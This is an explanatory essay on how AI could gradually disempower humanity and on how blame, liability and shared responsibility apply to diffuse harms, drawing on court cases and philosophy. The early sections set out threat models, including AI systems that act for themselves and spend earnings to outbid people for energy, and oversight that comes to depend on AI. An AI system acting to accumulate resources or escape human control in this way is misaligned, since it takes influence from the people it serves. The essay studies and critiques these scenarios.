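Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to restrain another, as people normally do, may only move the problem. If people lose their wages to machines, for example, voters can demand that the state share out the profits. But citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic hold over the state and now depend on it for their income. If the state tries to protect culture by controlling what AI companies may publish, it gains power over how people think about the state.

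Companies would also have more money for lobbying and advertising, which could win them looser rules and more public support. They already oppose some AI regulation to protect their profits. The public could become powerless without any of these companies wanting that, just as no household in the valley wanted a salt lake.

The outcome could be comfortable, as in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but have less and less influence over an economy that mostly serves machines. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in a world that is enormously wealthy by ordinary measures. This would combine both of the valley's losses, because people would lack the means to live independently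 and might no longer understand the systems they depended on well enough to propose another arrangement.

The argument explains how people might lose influence better than it explains why they could never regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, and it notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead there. A country might still recover if it relied on machines for everything yet kept trained officials and a working parliament. The danger would be much greater if it had let the skills of governing die out because the machines were doing so well.

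### Priced out by machines

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, describe how people could lose necessities without anyone seizing them. As factories make more machine workers, demand grows for land and other resources whose supply is fixed, which raises their price. Human workers become poorer, and the owners of those resources collect the gains.

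In a more extreme version, AI systems act for themselves and spend their earnings on energy and materials to make more AI. Suppose people do 99% of the spending on a fixed supply of energy and machines do 1%, so people get 99% of it. If people's spending stays the same and the machines' spending grows by 20% a year, people get about half of the energy after 25 years and about 1% after 50. They have as much money as before and the supply hasn't shrunk, but they can't buy enough energy, just as the Bengali labourers' wages could no longer buy enough rice.

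The population might shrink without anyone starving. If enough couples decided that they couldn't afford the space or schooling for another child, each generation would be smaller than the last, even though every purchase was lawful and every couple's choice was reasonable. This may be the closest anyone has come to describing how humanity could disappear through diffuse harm alone.

Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this is inevitable. Governments could tax the owners of scarce resources and give the money to everybody else. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the tax needn't make the economy less productive. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider forbidding people to sell their share of land and energy to machines, which would create a kind of human reservation. The ban would be necessary because machines could offer very high prices, and people who need money might sell, as many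 Bengali families sold their rice fields.

Cheaper goods can raise or lower land rent, depending on how much people spend on those goods in total. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with automated goods, a fixed resource such as land, and everything else. In a simple case, people have 100 to spend before rent, and the total rent on land equals what is left after they buy automated goods. If they spend 60 on those goods, rent is 40. If automation cuts that spending to 30, rent rises to 70. But if the goods become so cheap and attractive that people spend 70 on them, rent falls to 30.

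Song's preprint was written with extensive AI assistance and states that people still have to check its proofs by hand. Its basic point is simple enough to trust, but it doesn't cover Korinek and Stiglitz's more extreme case, because the model contains no machines that buy land for themselves. The model does show why ownership matters, since each person's use of land depends on both their income and how much land they own. If the two count equally, someone with almost no income who owns 1% of the land can still use about 0.5% of it.

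Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their extreme case requires some suspension of disbelief. It assumes that people don't own the machines, or can't enforce their ownership. If they owned the machines and could enforce that ownership, they would receive the machines' earnings and could afford the higher prices.

### A last push

Slow losses might also leave a society too fragile to survive a sudden shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and similar harms weaken institutions over many years, until a disturbance that a healthier society could have withstood causes a permanent collapse.

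She contrasts this with the more familiar picture of a superintelligent machine causing a sudden catastrophe. Ord, for example, wrote that he used "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", rather than several events that are bad in total. The difference may be smaller than it looks. In the valley, the death of the last person who could farm without the lake was decisive because nobody could recover the skill after that, though the neighbours at the funeral had no particular reason to realise it.

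Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have destroyed trust in public information. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This scenario depends on an attack, but the hypothesis doesn't require one. A solar storm that knocked out the same power grids would presumably have much the same effect.

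One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted all of it. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would last. Supply chains and schools recovered from the pandemic, even though it had reached nearly every country.

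She also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. She answers that the complexity is realistic and a reason to watch for warning signs in many areas at once. Such monitoring seems sensible as policy, but her answer is weak as evidence, because almost any run of bad news could fit the hypothesis until someone specifies how much damage would be too much.

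### Who could stop it

Owners and voters would still have legal control through most of this process, because shareholders own the companies that run AI systems and governments can tax those companies or take them over. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that legal control can stop giving people real influence. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones, and the boards that oversee AI might need other AI systems to understand it.

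People can rely on advice and still keep control. Ministers have always signed laws that they couldn't have drafted themselves. They keep control if they can get a second opinion and refuse the advice without disaster, and AI might make second opinions cheaper. Ownership is a weaker safeguard for people who own nothing. If a few thousand shareholders directed all the machines, humanity as a whole would still have options, but almost every individual might have none.

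AI systems that did what people wanted could warn us that we were losing influence and suggest what to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems obedient won't be enough, since each can follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need. The valley example partly supports them. In year 35 everyone could see from the old shoreline that the lake was falling, so even a very clever adviser would have added little by telling each household. The households needed a way to agree on a limit and enforce it. An adviser that could help a thousand households negotiate would be far more useful, and this possibility gets too little attention in the argument for gradual disempowerment.

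Slow change should also give people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike for rules on AI, protesters have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data.

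The machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička because they failed to stop mechanisation. He acknowledges that the riots often had only a short-lived direct effect, but thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects some people to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it, so the result might be a serious conflict rather than a peaceful correction. This makes the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since people could lose the conflict.

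His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways, and a single country that kept people in charge could show others how to recover. Kulveit and colleagues would say that rivals that gave AI more control over their armies and industries could overtake such a country. That is possible, but their conclusion then depends on the unproven assumption that AI-run countries would be so much stronger that no country could keep people in charge.

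Current evidence supports only the early steps of the argument. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. This harms those workers, but it doesn't show that they have lost influence. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer can still vote, retrain or join a union.

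*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's conversations with AI models. It treats this as less permanent and structural than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how the first might lead to the second. If people working with AI produce things that reflect human values less well, but work faster than people without AI, their work could displace work done without it.

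Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence more directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much popular culture people still create. These figures would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A government could partly test this by having a department work without AI for a month, while the department still employed people who remembered how to do so.

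## Blame and liability for a share of the harm

If a society lost its options through its own ordinary conduct, the people left with the result would probably look for someone to blame, or at least someone to pay. Blame and liability are both forms of backward-looking responsibility, but one can exist without the other. A man whose dog escapes through no fault of his own may owe his neighbour for the chickens it kills, though the neighbour may not blame him.

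### First ignorance, then necessity

People usually blame someone for a harm only if her conduct helped cause it, she knew or should have known of the risk, and she could reasonably have acted differently. Aristotle excused people who acted in ignorance or under force, and most later accounts of blame keep some version of both excuses.

A household at the original lake only partly meets the causal condition, because its 40 years of drawing water make the salt arrive just 73 days sooner.

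Over the years, households learn more about the harm but become less able to act differently. After two years the lake has lost only 400 of its 8,000 spare units, and nobody has much reason to add up how much water other people take. Nearly everyone could still go back to dry farming, but they don't know that they should. In year 35 everybody can see the old shoreline, but hardly anyone remembers how to farm without the lake. Most households therefore have an excuse nearly the whole time, first ignorance and then necessity.

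Neither excuse, though, covers a household that has noticed in year 20 that half the reserve is gone, and that still has a grandmother who knows when to plough. Many households could also draw a fifth less at any time, including year 35, unless they were very poor or had many children to feed. It seems fair to blame those that could and didn't, but not very much, because if one household cuts its draw by a fifth when the lake has five years left, the lake lasts less than two days longer.

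It is also hard to say what people should have known. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant, which usually means they once knowingly failed to find out. On this view, a household that never thought about the lake has an excuse, but one that turned away a surveyor because it feared his answer does not. Many philosophers reject the view because it is too generous to people who never think about their neighbours.

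### Doing one's part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher and legal scholar, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm without having made any difference to it. Under his complicity principle, a person who intentionally takes part in the wrong others do or the harm they cause is accountable for what they all do together, however little his own part mattered.

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city was already burning when many of them dropped their bombs. A crew that arrived late may have killed nobody who would otherwise have lived. Kutz still holds its members accountable for the firestorm, even if they didn't want anyone to die, because each intended to do his part in the raid. A violinist can similarly intend to play her part in a symphony that she couldn't play alone.

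This explains well why a sentry at a siege can't excuse himself by saying he turned back only one cart of grain. It may seem harsh on a cook at the airbase, who also did her part. But Kutz allows that the right response to each participant depends on their role and on who is responding, so a survivor might reasonably resent the pilot much more than the cook.

The households at the lake share no project, so the principle doesn't apply to them. An airman would hardly have flown to Dresden alone, but each household draws water to cook supper and would do so even if the other 999 moved away.

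Kutz recognised this difficulty. He suggested that people who pollute the air by driving take part in something close to a joint project, because they depend on one another to keep up a common way of life. His suggestion is somewhat plausible for the valley, where households gave up dry farming partly because their neighbours had. But a family that dry farmed for 39 years and sold its barley to the households on the shore also shared much of that way of life, and it would be odd to hold that family accountable for the missing water.

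The households could later start a joint project. Suppose they founded a water company and voted every year to keep pumping 1,000 units. A member who voted yes in year 20 would be taking part in that project, and he would know what the pumping was doing to the lake.

### An estate on the shore

Real contributors are rarely as equal as the thousand households. Suppose instead that one estate draws 300 units a year and 700 households draw one each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the lake turns salty if the yearly total exceeds 800. The total is 1,000, so the lake turns salty.

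Courts usually start with the "but-for" test, which treats conduct as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Without the estate, the others would draw 700 units and the lake would stay fresh, so the estate counts as a cause under this test. No single household does, because removing one would still leave a total of 999 units and the lake would still turn salty.

That answer depends on there being only one estate. If a second estate also drew 300 units, the total would be 1,300, and the lake would still turn salty if either one of them drew nothing. Neither estate would then be a cause, so each could clear itself by pointing to the other.

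In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to propose a test that avoids this, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under it, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, and the rest of that set would not have been enough.

By the NESS test, all 701 contributors caused the loss of the lake. The estate and any 501 households together draw 801 units, which is enough to ruin it. Without one of those households, the total falls to 800, which is not enough, so that household is a cause. So is every other household, because any of them could be among the 501. The estate is also a cause, because the 501 households do no damage without it. If there were two estates, both would be causes.

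NESS also handles two cases that trouble accounts of plural harm. A gunman who shoots a man who is already dead doesn't cause his death, because the shot could be sufficient to kill only a living victim. A blackbird singing nearby isn't a cause either, because any set of conditions that is sufficient with its song is also sufficient without it.

But under the test, almost everybody is a cause. Suppose a passing child drinks one cup from the lake. The estate, 500 households and the child together take slightly more than 800 units. Without the cup they take exactly 800, so under the test the child helped to ruin the lake. Wright could accept this, because he treats causation as a matter of fact and leaves other principles to settle who should answer for the harm. But then distinguishing the estate from the child depends almost entirely on those other principles.

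### Dividing the bill

Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. If two men plan and commit a murder together, each can be fully to blame. But victims shouldn't collect more in compensation than they lost, so anyone who wants all 701 contributors to pay needs a rule for dividing the total.

The obvious rule is to divide the loss in proportion to how much each party drew. The estate drew 300 of the 1,000 units, so it bears 30% of the loss, and each household, which drew one unit, bears 0.1%.

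Another rule uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It assigns each contributor a share of the result equal to the average difference they make. Suppose the 701 contributors arrive at the lake one at a time, in some order, and start drawing from it. One arrival pushes the total above 800, and we assign the whole loss to that contributor. We then average each contributor's assigned loss over every possible order.

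The estate pushes the total above 800 if at least 501 households arrive before it, since 501 + 300 = 801. The number of households ahead of it is equally likely to be any of the 701 values from 0 to 700. The estate pushes the total above 800 in the 200 cases from 501 to 700, so its share is 200/701, or 28.5%. The households divide the other 71.5% equally, about 0.102% each.

The two rules nearly agree here only because of the numbers in the example. Suppose the lake could withstand losing 999 units a year. The loss would then happen only if all 701 drew their water, and the estate would push the total over the limit only if it arrived last. Its Shapley share would be 1/701, or 0.14%, the same as that of a household drawing 1/300 as much.

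Shapley shares also change when people regroup. If the 700 households formed one cooperative, it and the estate would each bear 50%, because neither could ruin the lake alone. The estate would still bear 30% if shares were divided by quantity, however the households organised themselves.

We could also charge people only for what they took beyond a fair share. Dividing 800 units equally among 701 contributors gives each about 1.14. Every household took less than that, so the estate would pay for everything. But if 300 families live and work on the estate, each of them used one unit, just like the families outside it. The estate's owner could then reasonably argue that nobody there took more than anyone else.

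Quantity seems the safest basis for compensation, since nobody can change their share by merging or splitting up. But it is a poor guide to blame because it doesn't reflect how much each user needs the water. The estate might be filling ornamental ponds while a household uses its one unit to boil rice.

### Two hundred makers of one drug

American courts have had to divide a loss among many contributors when they could not tell which one had injured a particular person. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). From the 1940s until 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years after their exposure. Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour removed from her bladder. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she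 couldn't discover whose pills her mother had taken.

The judges first considered existing rules. In a 1948 case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and one shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. But both possible culprits were in court in that case, while Sindell's appeal involved only five of some 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made her mother's pills.

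Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court replied that this was "parallel or imitative conduct", which is common in any industry, and that she had not alleged a shared plan to skip the tests or warnings. Kutz's principle has the same difficulty with the lake, because households that copy their neighbours don't thereby join them in a project.

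The court then made a new rule. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

The rule is easier to defend over many cases than in a single case. Suppose the drug injured 1,000 women, and one company sold a tenth of it. That company probably injured about 100 of them, though nobody knows which. If all 1,000 sue and the company pays a tenth of each woman's damages, it pays about as much as it would if everyone knew whom it had injured.

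Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the woman suing it. He also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share. The Supreme Court of California later held that 10% of the national market was not enough. Courts in several other states rejected the market-share rule. In 1989, New York's highest court went further than California's and made companies pay for the total risk they had created, even if they could prove that a particular woman took another company's pills.

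The New York version fits the lake case better, but an important difference remains. Each DES daughter was injured by one company's pills, and only the evidence of which company was missing. At the lake, every household took water from all its neighbours, and perfect records would only confirm this.

The victims of DES also weren't its makers. At the original lake, each household would owe every neighbour 0.1% of that neighbour's loss and be owed the same amount in return, so all the debts would cancel. They would also cancel in the estate example if everyone lost in proportion to what they drew. If the households lost 700 between them and the estate lost 300, the estate would owe the households 30% of 700, which is 210, and they would owe it 70% of 300, which is also 210.

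Proportional liability therefore transfers money only when some people contributed more to a harm than they suffered from it. A child born in the valley in year 41 suffers from the water shortage but never drew any water. The people who did are dead or as thirsty as she is, and if everyone has lost everything, nobody can pay her compensation.

### A house below a glacier

Climate change is much better suited to proportional liability, because many of the people it harms most have emitted very little. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a house below a glacial lake and fears that melting ice will cause a flood. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for part of the cost of protecting it. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, RWE had produced 0.38% of global emissions, so he asked it to pay the same share of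 the costs, roughly €17,000.

RWE's share of emissions depends on which emissions are counted. *Haftung für globale Emissionen*, by the German parliament's research service, puts it at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions.

A regional court in Essen dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, and that nobody could trace a particular harm to one emitter once all the emissions had mixed. This reasoning applies the but-for test, and a household at the lake could have used the same defence.

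On 28 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (2025) also rejected the claim, but for a different reason. It found that Lliuya had not proved that his property was in concrete danger. According to RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025), the court's experts put the risk of a flood reaching it at 1% over the next 30 years.

The judges nevertheless accepted that an emitter could be liable for such a danger. They said RWE could be liable only for its share, because the number of contributors was indefinite. The provision of German law that Lliuya used protects property even if the person threatening it is not at fault, so an emitter could be liable without being to blame.

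Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer set out the court's reasoning in *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The court held that every emission adds to climate change, so the alleged risk would be slightly lower without RWE's emissions. It thought RWE could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s at the latest. It also held that complying with public law did not protect the company from a private claim.

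RWE's defenders had warned that if 0.38% was enough, everyone could sue everyone. The court answered that a contribution has to be large compared with those of other emitters. RWE, one of the world's largest emitters, meets that test, but a private person or a farm does not. At the lake, the same rule would make the estate liable and not the households. This sensibly keeps 700 families out of court, but if the estate pays only its 30%, nobody pays the other 70%. At the original lake, where all thousand contributors are equal, the rule would make no one liable.

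Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the court's remarks on liability are not binding, because it didn't need them to dismiss the case. RWE stresses that the court never examined whether the company's emissions had contributed to this particular risk, and says that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

Grimm and Schirmer, writing for Verfassungsblog, argue by contrast that the court's experts left out rockfalls and assumed past conditions would continue, although thawing mountains are likely to become less stable. If they are right, the court underestimated the danger, though the experts also expected any flood that reached the house to do little damage.

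### Leaving out Chevron

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, offer a way to trace losses to a single company. They run a climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions. The difference in warming is that company's contribution. They work out how much hotter this made the five hottest days of the year in each region, then use earlier research on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

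By this method, Chevron caused about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C the world had warmed by 2020. The extra heat cost the world an estimated $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The estimate for all 111 companies in the study is $28 trillion.

Leaving out one contributor at a time would be a poor way to divide liability for the lake, because it assigns the whole loss to the estate and nothing to anyone else. The method works much better for heat losses, which Callahan and Mankin find rise almost in proportion to emissions. The losses from the five largest companies come to about $9 trillion whether one removes each company separately and adds the results or removes all five together.

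The estimates are less certain for single events. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the estimate for Chevron ranges from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of nearly $8 billion.

An emitter's liability also depends on the year from which its emissions are counted. An emitter responsible for 5% of emissions since 1850 caused about $4.2 trillion in losses. A 5% share of emissions since 1977, the year of the first successful forecast of warming reported from inside ExxonMobil, caused $3.3 trillion. For emissions since 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus, the figure is $2.5 trillion. A court that required knowledge as well as causation would probably count from one of the later dates.

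These figures leave out the benefits of the energy the companies sold. Callahan and Mankin reply that a drug's usefulness doesn't excuse its maker for failing to warn of side effects. That is a fair answer to a complaint about failing to warn, but less so to a complaint about selling fuel at all.

A more awkward problem is that the method also assumes the rest of the oil trade would have been the same without Chevron. If Chevron had never pumped any oil, other companies would presumably have sold some of it instead. Most of the emissions also came from customers who burned the fuel. The same tonne of carbon dioxide could be attributed to an oil company, a carmaker, a driver and a government. Each may have helped cause it, but the victims can't collect full damages from all four for the same harm.

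Callahan and Mankin think science is no longer an obstacle to these claims, though they don't predict that courts will accept them. Only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had produced liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

### States and their duties

States are easier to hold responsible than households, because they have accepted duties towards one another. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what those duties require in the case of climate change. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but other courts take them seriously.

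The judges held that a state is responsible if it breaches an obligation, whether or not the breach does any harm. The breach could be a failure to regulate companies, for example, or a decision to subsidise fossil fuels, but emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself a breach. Causation matters only when another state seeks reparation.

The judges require a state to show, in each case, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. They rejected the argument by some governments that nobody could establish causation when a harm is so diffuse, and the argument by others that courts should presume it. An injured state may bring a claim against one responsible state without involving all the others.

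Foster (2025) says that the opinion "sketches a pathway" for establishing causation, but the judges left the division of responsibility to later cases and did not say how small a contribution could still count.

Separating breach from damage would help a great deal at the lake, but only if there were a rule to breach. If a council set a quota of 0.8 units, a household that drew one unit would have broken it, and nobody would need to argue about days of fresh water.

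### Using up the future

The recent case that comes closest to treating lost options as the injury itself is *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026), decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). Three leaders of an environmental and consumer association had sued a carmaker whose cars accounted for about 0.2% of global emissions. They wanted it to stop selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030 unless making and driving them added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere.

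They argued that countries can emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide and still meet their climate targets, and that the carmaker was using up too much of that amount. They said governments would later have to impose drastic limits on travel, heating, food and much else, so every car sold now would reduce people's freedom in the future. They didn't claim that the cars would flood their homes.

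In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court had already accepted a similar argument against the German state, holding that legislators may not let people emit so much today that unbearable restrictions become unavoidable later. The BGH thought there was much to suggest that the law also protects individuals against such losses in private disputes, but it rejected the claim on 23 March 2026. Germany has a rough national emissions budget, but no single company or consumer has a binding one. The judges also could not attribute future laws to the carmaker, because legislators would decide what to restrict. The BGH (2026) rejected a parallel appeal on the same day.

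This ruling doesn't overturn the reasoning in Lliuya's case, which concerned a physical danger to property. But the judges insisted that legislators should divide the burden of cutting emissions, so they are less likely to welcome a large role for private lawsuits.

The campaigners' arithmetic was sound, but they had no figure for the carmaker's own allowance. Until somebody divides up the 800 units, a household at the lake could likewise reply that it has no set share. That reply is uncomfortable because people can use up the whole supply while they wait for the division.

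### No meter for ideas

None of these methods yet fits memetic lock-in. Courts can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and boxes of pills, but nobody measures how much of an idea each person has passed on. Counting lessons or posts would give a lesson that every pupil ignored the same weight as a remark that one of them remembered for life. Nobody knows, either, how many people can hold the same belief before a population loses the ability to revise it, whereas the lake can spare a known 800 units each year.

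Suppose we did have perfect records. In the earlier example of an information cascade, the first two households choose the wrong seed and the other 998 copy them. Each household bears 0.1% of the responsibility if we divide it equally, but the first two bear nearly all of it if we divide it by influence. Yet those two did nothing wrong, because they followed their own tests honestly and could not have known that everyone else would stop relying on theirs.

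Blame is also difficult because people who pass on an idea usually believe it, so they don't know they are doing harm. If the idea is already locked in, they may be unable to imagine teaching anything else. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams warns against excusing people too quickly on these grounds, because what looks like blindness caused by a culture is often a choice not to look. Her warning applies to a parent who has heard a good case for dry farming and changes the subject, but much less to the parent's grandchildren, who have never heard one.

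Spreading an idea also requires listeners to accept it, whereas water taken from the lake is gone whatever the neighbours think. A listener may have weighed the idea carefully, and the speaker can reasonably say that accepting it was the listener's decision.

Most democracies protect expression for reasons like these. In the United States, since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A father who tells his children that dry farming is old-fashioned meets neither condition. If a court could make him pay because too many other parents had said the same, it would have to decide which ideas deserve to spread, and it would have the power to make that decision permanent.

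The law makes exceptions for fraud, defamation and false advertising. Callahan and Mankin mention lawsuits over climate disinformation that fossil fuel companies allegedly spread. Those suits concern particular speakers who, the plaintiffs say, knew their claims were false. They don't cover the millions of people who repeated the same claims in good faith, although a false belief is probably hardest to dislodge once people like them hold it.

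## Responsibility for changing what causes the harm

A father who tells his children that dry farming is old-fashioned owes nobody damages, but he may still have a forward-looking duty, such as letting an old woman next door who knows dry farming teach them.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for what a government does, because many officials contribute to its decisions in different ways. He called this the problem of many hands. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors define the problem more strictly, according to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They say it arises only when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible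 for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible.

Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that we can often find responsible individuals by describing the failure more precisely. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Particular people skipped particular safety precautions, even if perhaps nobody caused "the environmental damage". Their managers aren't excused by not knowing which worker would skip which precaution, since competent managers expect some workers to skip precautions and guard against it.

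The damage can be far greater than people can fairly be blamed for, even when all their individual mistakes are counted. Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve this, because many of the consequences fall on its members, whether or not they were careful.

Thompson proposes making named people responsible for how an organisation works in future. He criticises the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission blamed much of the failure on a lack of imagination, which gave no particular person anything to fix. Thompson would have investigators separate personal mistakes from structural faults, then appoint overseers to watch the structure and change it when necessary. If the overseers neglect this, it will be clear that they are to blame for the next failure.

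The households in the valley could appoint a warden to measure the lake every spring and report what she found. If she stopped measuring, she would be to blame for that, even though she drew no more water than anyone else. But the households would first need some way to appoint her.

### Three councillors and three strangers

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms views, has aims and acts on them fairly consistently. It can be held responsible if it also faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

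A group can even act on a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a council of three will build a new pump only if the lake can spare the water, the valley can afford the pump, and the land it waters will grow crops. Each councillor doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one. The council therefore builds the pump, although all three councillors think it is a mistake. They could have rejected the pump in a direct vote, but the council would then have refused to build it even though a majority accepted each condition for building it.

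If the pump ruins the lake, each councillor can truthfully say that he was against it, even though the council chose to build it. We might still blame them for not speaking up when they realised that nobody wanted the pump.

The thousand households are not an agent in this sense, because they have no procedure for deciding anything together. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In one of her cases, a building collapses and traps a man who is bleeding badly. Three strangers could free him if they worked together, but they can't agree on a method, and he dies. Held thought the three could be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one.

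One objection is that only an agent can have a duty, and three strangers are not an agent. Stephanie Collins replied in 2013 that the duties belong to the individuals, who must each take steps towards forming a group that can act, such as proposing a plan or going along with somebody else's. This seems better than Held's version because it lets us distinguish a stranger who kept trying to organise the others from one who walked away.

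At the lake, a household could circulate a pledge to cut water use by two-fifths, which would take effect once 500 households had signed. Together they would save 200 units a year, enough to stop the lake falling. Nobody would have to cut back until enough others had signed, so nobody could refuse on the grounds that acting alone is pointless. But the other 500 households would get a stable lake without using less water, and each household would rather be one of them. A pledge under which all thousand cut their use by a fifth would be fairer, but any one household could block it by refusing to sign.

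### Shirts and shoppers

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of these duties by asking what shoppers owe to the people who make their clothes. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes factories where most workers are women or girls, some 13 or 14 years old, and a shift can last 16 hours. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who hired smaller factories, which also sent work out to people's homes. The small factories were often close to bankruptcy, and their owners could say with some justice that they couldn't afford to treat workers better.

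Young says a structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power over them or a wide range of opportunities. It can result from people pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young imagines Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling the building she lives in. Sandy finds another flat but can't afford the deposit, so she and her children face homelessness, although nobody has treated her badly.

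The original lake only partly fits this definition. The households are under threat, but no group dominates them or prospers at their expense. The definition fits much better if there is a large estate on the shore, or if we compare the people who enjoyed the lake with those born after it turned salty. Still, it would be odd if the households had no duty to save the lake just because they would all suffer equally.

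Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for someone who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and then blame them or make them pay. She keeps this model for factory managers who break the law or have workers beaten. For structural injustice she adds the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. It differs from the liability model in five ways:

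1. It doesn't isolate culprits. Convicting a brutal manager doesn't release the clothing company or its customers from responsibility.
2. It questions background conditions. Under the liability model, a harm is a departure from an acceptable normal state. Young asks whether the normal state is itself acceptable.
3. It looks forward more than back. The purpose is to change a process that will otherwise go on doing harm.
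4. The responsibility is shared. Each person bears it personally, but nobody can identify exactly which part of the outcome is theirs.
5. People can fulfil it only by acting together. One shopper's boycott won't change conditions in a factory.

The model fits the lake well because the harm comes from a practice everyone regards as normal, drawing one unit of water a year. A household that cuts its own use but never tries to get the others to agree on a limit hasn't done enough.

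Dry farming is different because one family could keep the skill alive by teaching it to its children. Young's fifth condition is therefore too strict for harms that a single person can prevent by preserving an alternative. Keeping the skill alive is the most urgent part, and the family would need help only later, to teach everyone else.

### Who should do more

People who share responsibility don't all have to do the same amount. A longer version of Young's paper, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), adds four considerations for deciding what to do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

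People with more power over a process should usually do more to change it. A large clothing company can demand better conditions from a factory, but a small subcontractor might lose the order by asking for a higher price. In the valley, an estate that draws 300 units a year could do far more than a household that draws one.

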